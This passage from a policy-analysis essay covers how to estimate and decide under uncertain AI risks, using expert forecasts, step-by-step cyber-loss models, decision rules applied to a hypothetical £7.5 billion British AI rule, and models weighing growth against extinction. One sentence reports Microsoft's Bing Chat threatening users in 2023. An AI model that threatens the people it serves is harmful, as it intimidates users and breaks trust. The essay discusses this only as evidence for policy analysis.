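When 65 of the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The trial compared only about five successes against four, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit from the models, and developers have since released better ones. Still, it shows why a condition such as "passes a virology test" is a poor trigger for changing a risk estimate by a factor of five. A written test measures knowledge, but the novices also needed practical laboratory skills.

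AI passed a test sooner than the forecasters expected, but it helped beginners with lab work less than they expected. Because the questions were narrow, these errors could be corrected within months.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Active Site's trial works much like a test question for experts. The risk analyst Roger Cooke built a method of expert elicitation around such questions, and engineers and scientists have used it to assess hazards such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Along with the question of interest, the analyst asks experts to estimate quantities that the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

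Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well on test questions. Suppose two experts each give a range for the answers to 20 such questions. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall below the range about once, above it about once, and in each half of the range about nine times. The first expert matches this exactly and scores 1. For the second, the truth falls five times in each of the four places, so it lies outside the range ten times instead of the expected two. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 tries, so the second expert scores about 1/7,000. If the first expert puts the chance of some disaster at 0.1 per cent and the second puts it at 5 per cent, a plain average gives 2.55 per cent. Cooke's weighting gives almost exactly 0.1 per cent if their ranges are equally wide. The method also rewards narrower ranges, so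 experts can't gain weight by giving uselessly wide ones.

Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on test questions makes sense only if those questions resemble the real one. For extinction they do not seem to. The 2022 tournament found almost no link between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs, so weighting its participants by accuracy would barely have changed the result. For epidemics, Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had forecast the trial best. Their median for the outbreak was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for everyone, and it fell to 0.10 per cent after they saw the results. This suggests a somewhat lower risk, but 15 people and one trial are a weak basis for weights. The underwriters in the "dark speculation" proposal would need a similar check.

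### Modelling a harm step by step

An analyst can ask experts about each step leading to a disaster instead of asking for the probability of the whole disaster. SaferAI, a French research organisation, has done this for cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from mass phishing to espionage by states.

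Each model multiplies four factors to get a yearly loss: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. If 20 gangs each attack 50 times a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, the loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 25, the attacks to 60, the success rate to 3 per cent and the damage to $1.2 million, the loss becomes $54 million. The total almost triples, although no factor rises by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way, so overestimating all four factors by 30 per cent also nearly triples the answer.

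The researchers used reports on past attacks to estimate the loss without AI. To estimate AI's effect, they asked experts how each factor would change if an AI system could solve particular tasks in two public tests of hacking skill. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they invited agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts then discussed one another's reasons and answered again. One scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert, so for the other scenarios the team used a language model to play five invented experts.

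In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a future system able to do everything in the two tests. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and their results support this advice. In the scenario that both groups assessed, human experts expected AI to increase the risk far more than the simulated experts did, in places by over ten times as much. In two scenarios AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts attributed this partly to clumsy tools slowing skilled attackers down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average.

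Simulated experts are attractive because real ones are scarce and slow, but the evidence on them is mixed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, while their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports an error in estimating ransom payments. The data sheet said that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay hand over $550,000. Asked about the size of a payment, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. A model that multiplies by the payment rate elsewhere would then count the rate twice. The error disappeared when the researchers worded the question more precisely, and human experts could easily make the same one. At a 2026 workshop, *Open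 Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, participants noted that human expert groups disagree with one another, so agreement with humans is itself an uncertain standard.

A step-by-step model lets people identify which steps they disagree about. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of a "significant" rise in losses is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise is clearly wrong if next year's losses are similar to last year's. They also want regulators to be able to set limits on risk itself. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do, without estimating how much harm would follow.

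The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits companies that sign it to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It accepts scores, risk matrices and verbal descriptions as well as figures, so a company can comply without giving any number that an outsider could later prove wrong.

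Breaking a harm into steps does not guarantee agreement either, as the laboratory-accident estimates showed. But readers could trace most of the gap between Lipsitch's and Fouchier's estimates to two assumptions, which nobody can do for the gap between the estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent.

### A probability, a range or no number

A single central probability or expected loss is defensible when analysts can regularly check it against events and correct it. Cybercrime is the clearest case. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. An analyst can put those figures in a table, with a range, and update them each year.

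The evidence supports at most a range for the probability of an AI-enabled epidemic. Before the trial, the middle half of the 77 forecasters put the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak between 0.005 and 1 per cent. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, but the range can still show whether some policies are worth their cost. If an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, each death is valued at $10 million, and a measure would halve the risk, the measure's yearly benefit is $25 million at the low end and $5 billion at the high end. A measure that costs $10 million a year is therefore worth its cost at both ends, and one that costs $10 billion a year is not worth it at either. For a measure that costs $500 million a year, the analyst should report that the answer depends on which forecasters are right.

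The total should not include a figure for human extinction. Estimates from experts and superforecasters run from nearly zero to above 12 per cent, they did not converge after months of argument, and no test can yet show whose judgement to trust. An analyst can still report each group's median as a record of opinion, along with the group's reasons, and state how much the policy would need to reduce the risk to break even. Declining to give a probability is honest only if the rest of the document does not treat the risk as zero.

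Readers can often spot a misleading number without checking the mathematics. It may lack a defined event or a date, like the "10 per cent chance of doom" quoted in interviews. It may have more digits than its source can support. The 0.38 per cent from the tournament is a correct median, but half of that group gave answers between roughly zero and 1 per cent, so "well under 1 per cent" is just as informative. Several sources may also seem to confirm a number when all of them rely on the same poll.

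The best test of a probability estimate is whether the forecaster can say what evidence would change it, and by how much. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said in advance how a repeat of the trial could change theirs. If it found that 25 per cent of novices succeed with AI's help and only 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, or at one in a million, but cannot name any finding that would change the figure is expressing a conviction as a number.

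## Choosing and reporting when estimates differ widely

Governments often have to decide on a rule while forecasters still disagree about the risk. If one group puts the risk near zero and another puts it at 5 per cent, the decision depends partly on how officials handle the disagreement. Economists and philosophers have proposed several methods for doing this, and two careful officials who use different ones can reach opposite conclusions from the same estimates.

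### Five decision rules on one example

Suppose an AI rule would cost £7.5 billion over ten years, like option 3 in the British assessment. It would halve the chance of a disaster costing £2,000 billion, which is equivalent to a million deaths valued at £2 million each. Some advisers put the chance of that disaster within the decade near zero, and more worried ones put it at 5 per cent. The table gives the expected loss in billions of pounds, including the cost of the rule. The last column shows the expected loss if the more worried advisers' estimate is 1 per cent instead.

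| | Risk near zero | Risk 5% | Risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Rule | 7.5 | 57.5 | 17.5 |

Officials who use **expected value** give each group's belief a weight and choose the option with the lower average loss. If the worried advisers correctly put the risk at 5 per cent, the rule prevents £50 billion of expected loss. Giving their view a weight of 15 per cent makes the average saving £7.5 billion, which equals the cost, so officials would adopt the rule at any higher weight. If the worried advisers put the risk at 1 per cent, the rule prevents only £10 billion of expected loss, and the break-even weight rises to 75 per cent. In both cases, officials would adopt the rule only if the weighted average estimate of the risk exceeded 0.75 per cent.

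A government that weights the competing estimates and acts on the average should do well over thousands of ordinary decisions, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. They can't cancel out for a catastrophe that may happen once or never. A tiny chance of a vast loss can also outweigh everything else in the average, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. Nobody can say what the weights should be, either. Officials with no idea whether the risk is 5 per cent or near zero might give each estimate a half, but if someone then splits "near zero" into "zero" and "one in a million", equal weighting cuts the share for 5 per cent to a third.

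Under **maximin**, officials choose the option with the best worst case and need no weights. If the worst case is a 5 per cent risk, they compare a loss of £100 billion without the rule with one of £57.5 billion with it, and adopt the rule. They would also adopt it if the worst case were a 1 per cent risk. Maximin makes sense when one outcome would be unbearable, but it lets a single adviser who says 5 per cent override a hundred who say zero. If "worst case" instead means the disaster itself, the worst outcome is £2,000 billion without the rule and £2,007.5 billion with it, because the rule only halves the chance of disaster. Officials would then reject every costly safety measure that left any chance of the disaster.

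Regret is the gap between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost, once the truth is known. If the government adopts the rule and the risk was near zero, its regret is £7.5 billion. If it does nothing and the risk was 5 per cent, its regret is £42.5 billion. **Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the rule. If the higher estimate were 1 per cent instead, doing nothing would bring a regret of at most £2.5 billion, so the government would reject the rule. The choice switches when the higher estimate is 1.5 per cent. This approach suits disputes about AI because it counts a needless rule and a missed disaster as the same kind of mistake.

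Its weakness is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. In the 1 per cent case, suppose the government also considers a strict rule that costs £9 billion and removes 95 per cent of the risk. If the risk is real, the strict rule cuts the total loss to £10 billion, so the regret of doing nothing rises to £10 billion. The strict rule's largest regret is £9 billion, and the original rule's is still £7.5 billion. The government now adopts the original rule, which it rejected before the strict rule was proposed. Lobbyists on either side could exploit this.

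A **fixed risk ceiling** works like the limit on catastrophic failures in aviation. With a ceiling of 3 per cent for the decade, the government adopts the rule if the risk is 5 per cent, since the rule lowers it to 2.5 per cent, and does nothing if the risk is 1 per cent. A ceiling is easy to explain, and it stops officials from trading some people's safety for other people's profit. But it ignores cost. With a ceiling of 2 per cent, the rule doesn't lower the risk enough in the 5 per cent case, even though it saves a net £42.5 billion, and the government has to find something stricter whatever it costs. Officials also need an agreed probability to know whether anyone has breached the ceiling.

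**Robust decision making**, developed by researchers at RAND, tests each option in many possible futures. The analyst looks for an option that is tolerable in nearly all of them and redesigns options to do better in the futures where they fail. In the example, three levels of risk (zero, 1 and 5 per cent), three shares of the risk that the rule might remove (25, 50 and 75 per cent) and three costs (£4.4 billion, £7.5 billion and £21.9 billion, the range in the British sensitivity tests) give 27 futures. If an option counts as tolerable when it ends up no more than £10 billion worse than the alternative, having no rule fails in nine futures and the rule fails in five.

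All five failures happen at the highest cost, which assumes that a third of AI systems count as high-risk instead of 8 per cent. Ministers could therefore write the narrower coverage into the rule and keep its cost to £7.5 billion. If the narrower version still removes as much risk, it is tolerable in all 27 futures. This method helps ministers improve the rule without settling the probability. But the result depends on the futures and the £10 billion limit that the analyst chose. With a limit of £5 billion, the improved rule would fail whenever the risk is zero and the cost is £7.5 billion.

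#### Starting small and buying evidence

Governments can adopt part of a rule and keep what Gibson and Tang call a "real option" to change it later. Suppose the government begins with the part that covers companies selling AI, which costs about £0.6 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. In the 5 per cent case, this part saves £10 billion, so its benefits match its cost if the worried view gets a weight of 6 per cent. In the 1 per cent case, the required weight is 30 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the full rule.

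Officials can also calculate what evidence is worth. With a 15 per cent weight on the 5 per cent case, adopting the full rule immediately gains nothing on average. If officials could first learn who was right, they would adopt it only in the 5 per cent case, where it is worth £42.5 billion. The average gain would then be £6.4 billion, which is the most they should pay for perfect information. But in the 5 per cent case, each year spent waiting for that information loses about a tenth of the £42.5 billion.

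A government that demands strong evidence before imposing even a duty to report may never get that evidence, because some of it will be disclosed only if a law requires it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

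### Precaution when nobody knows the probability

Maximin is close to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* argues that decision theory leads to this principle when extreme risks from AI are uncertain. A Lawfare article recommends maximin when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life in international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if courts accepted that duty, a minister would still have to choose between a reporting requirement, the £7.5 billion rule and a ban.

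Sunstein, the former head of OIRA, has long criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle. *The Paralyzing Principle* points out that every option, including inaction, carries some risk, so a government that took precautions against all risks could not choose any option. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but names four conditions under which it becomes attractive.

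*Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein 2024) gives the fullest account of cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something intolerable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to climate change and genetically modified crops, adding that the threat must be realistic.

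The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. People don't need a special principle to justify removing a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing to do it. In real disputes they would give up a lot, and Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. There may also be many such threats, and a society that spent heavily to remove each of 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left to deal with a terrible but not catastrophic event that had a 90 per cent chance of happening.

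Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much the government gives up by avoiding it. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, the government would ban it, but the possible loss is too small to justify giving up the possible gain. When one option's worst case is far worse and the government gives up little by avoiding it, strong protection is reasonable even without an estimate of its probability.

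The £7.5 billion rule does fairly well on these questions. It costs less than 0.4 per cent of the loss from the disaster and lets AI development continue. A permanent ban on advanced AI does badly, because it gives up gains that could be enormous. The same uncertainty can therefore justify a testing rule without justifying a ban. But Sunstein's test needs a list of outcomes, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can complete one for the most advanced AI. Officials can compare the worst cases they have thought of, and should say that their list is incomplete.

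#### The case against regulating for existential risk

The legal scholar John McGinnis (2022) thinks precaution of this kind would do harm. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, he calls the case against such regulation overwhelming. He argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable, so they would hold back useful work. A national rule might strengthen hostile countries that ignored it, and an international rule would fail because nobody can verify that a country has stopped a line of research. McGinnis would instead subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which he thinks would also teach people more about the dangers.

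The argument that dangerous research is hard to identify is strongest against controls on research. A rule that requires developers to test finished models doesn't depend on predicting which research will turn out badly, though the tests have to be good. Subsidies for safe research have a similar weakness to research controls, since officials who can't recognise dangerous research would also struggle to recognise safe research.

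The argument about other countries is harder to answer. If the British rule pushed research towards less careful developers abroad, it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, objects more generally that a rule may prevent a particular harm and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation enough. Yun therefore recommends the relatively restrained approach that governments took to the early internet. How much a rule slows innovation is an empirical question that belongs in the analysis alongside the harm prevented.

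### Growth and extinction on one scale

The £7.5 billion rule lowers a risk while AI development continues. Economists and philosophers have also modelled the larger choice of whether to develop very powerful AI, and how fast, by measuring growth and catastrophe in the same units of human welfare.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, final version 2024) models an AI that makes people 10 per cent richer every year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption per person. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less and less to a life they already value. In the model, society should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

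How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, measured here by how quickly extra money loses its value. At a level of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. At a level of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent, and at 3 the total risk is 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not run the AI at all, whichever of these levels applies. Jones describes both yearly risk figures as "completely made up".

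In a second version of the model, the danger occurs only once and AI can lengthen lives. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with death rates halved | Infinite wealth at once | The same, with death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

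At higher levels of risk aversion, infinite wealth adds little because well-being has a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 2, the average American already has 6 units a year out of a possible 7, so even unlimited consumption adds only one. Ordinary growth would eventually supply about half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which is why the acceptable risk is only about 7 per cent. Longer lives have no such ceiling, and dying of cancer is the same loss to the person as dying because of AI, so a large cut in ordinary deaths can offset a large risk of extinction.

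Jones points out that the model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, which many would reject. It also leaves out spending on safety, the subject of Jones's 2025 paper, and the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

#### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models waiting. Industries can switch one by one from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may be harmful. If it is, some industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up.

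Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, the damage is one to five times the output of the industries using the technology, and half of those industries cannot stop using it. The chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without harm, and to about 3 per cent after 40. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, it is almost 60 years.

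Faster growth justifies slower adoption because, in the model, a more powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices proportionally less. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

The model also assumes that society learns about the danger over time, however few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, as McGinnis's proposal for subsidies implies, they learn less by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this question for later work and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevents misuse. They also find that private firms adopt too quickly when others bear part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the industries where it could do the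 most harm until the risk has fallen, and let the rest use it.

#### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

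Bostrom then allows for a delay in which researchers make the system safer. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year. If the AI risk is 20 per cent, 80 per cent of those people would otherwise have survived the launch, so a year's delay lowers the chance of survival by about 2 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only while research lowers the AI risk by at least that much each year. In most of the cases Bostrom tries, the best delay is a few years at most. Often the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it while researchers test the real system.

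These results depend on the assumption that nearly everyone alive would get the longer life. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist, so his analysis treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of the present population. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared online, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on its numbers. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could push research underground or into military programmes. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent".

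Jones and Bostrom agree that longer lives could justify a large risk much more readily than higher incomes could. An official who uses their results therefore needs evidence of whether, and by how much, AI would lengthen lives before debating risk aversion. For the £7.5 billion rule, the equivalent question is how many treatments the rule would delay.

### One table for both sides

The table below reports the example over the same ten years and for British residents only. Both sides of the comparison in each column have AI of the same ability, following the last of the earlier tests of a benefit figure. "Modest" AI remains an assistant to human workers, and "strong" AI can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The rule includes the limit on coverage that keeps its cost to £7.5 billion.

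| Effect over ten years, £ billion | Modest AI | Strong AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to firms and government | -7.5 (-4.4 to -7.5) | -7.5 (-4.4 to -7.5) | Fair |
| Growth delayed | -6.6 (0 to -13.2) | -12.9 (0 to -25.9) | Poor |
| Disaster risk removed | 0 | +50 (+25 to +75) | Very poor |
| Total | -14.1 (-4.4 to -20.7) | +29.6 (-8.4 to +70.6) | Very poor |

An estimate is "fair" if others can check it against wages, hours and prices, "poor" if it multiplies a forecast by a guess about the rule's effect, and "very poor" if the probability itself is in dispute. The growth row assumes that the rule delays 0.5 per cent of what AI adds to output, with a range of 0 to 1 per cent. AI adds £1.3 trillion over the decade in the modest AI case, based on the IMF economists' 2026 forecast, and £2.6 trillion in the strong AI case, based on the government's figure of £47 billion a year.

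Under minimax regret, the government still adopts the rule, since the largest regret is £14.1 billion with it and £29.6 billion without it. Under expected value, the rule now breaks even only if the strong case has a weight of at least 32 per cent, up from 15, because the table includes the growth that the rule delays. If strong AI brings a 1 per cent risk instead of 5, the rule loses money in both columns. The same happens if strong AI is worth more than about £8.5 trillion over the decade, since even a short delay would then be very expensive.

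The next table lists the effects that have no assigned monetary value. The recommendation under minimax regret is to adopt the rule, and each row shows how large that effect alone would have to be to change the recommendation or substantially strengthen it.

| Effect without a price | Side | Size that matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatments delayed | Cost | About 3,900 deaths over ten years reverse the recommendation | Poor |
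| Higher prices and less choice | Cost | About £11 a year for each resident reverses it | Poor |
| Research moves to less careful countries | Cost | Adding 0.8 percentage points to the risk, if AI is strong, reverses it | Very poor |
| Everyday harms prevented, such as fraud and discrimination | Benefit | £14 billion over ten years justifies the rule even if AI stays modest | Poor |
| Deaths abroad and future generations | Benefit | No size reverses it | Very poor |

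If the rule imposes the same extra cost whether AI stays modest or becomes strong, that cost counts twice under minimax regret. It raises the regret from adopting the rule if AI stays modest and lowers the regret from rejecting it if AI is strong. An extra cost of about £7.75 billion, half the £15.5 billion gap between the two regrets, is therefore enough to reverse the recommendation. At £2 million per death, that is about 3,900 deaths, roughly the number caused by a nine-month delay to a drug that prevents 5,000 British deaths a year. A health economist can check whether the rule would cause such a delay. McGinnis's objection about other countries can also be stated as a claim about 0.8 percentage points of risk, which people can debate.

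Officials should not delete a row because its evidence is poor. Casper and colleagues note that people resisting regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels repeatedly called for more evidence first. They also note that a record without disasters can mislead, as NASA's engineers found when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. The growth row should also stay, although its evidence is poor too.

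Most readers will see only the summary, so it has to include the condition for adopting the rule as well as the estimates. Here, an official could write: "The rule loses about £14 billion if AI stays modest and gains about £30 billion if AI becomes strong and brings a 5 per cent risk of disaster. On average, it is worth adopting if ministers think the strong case is at least one-third likely." A minister who thinks the strong case is less likely than that could start with the £0.6 billion first stage, which has a net benefit in the strong case unless it delays more than about 0.36 per cent of AI's growth.
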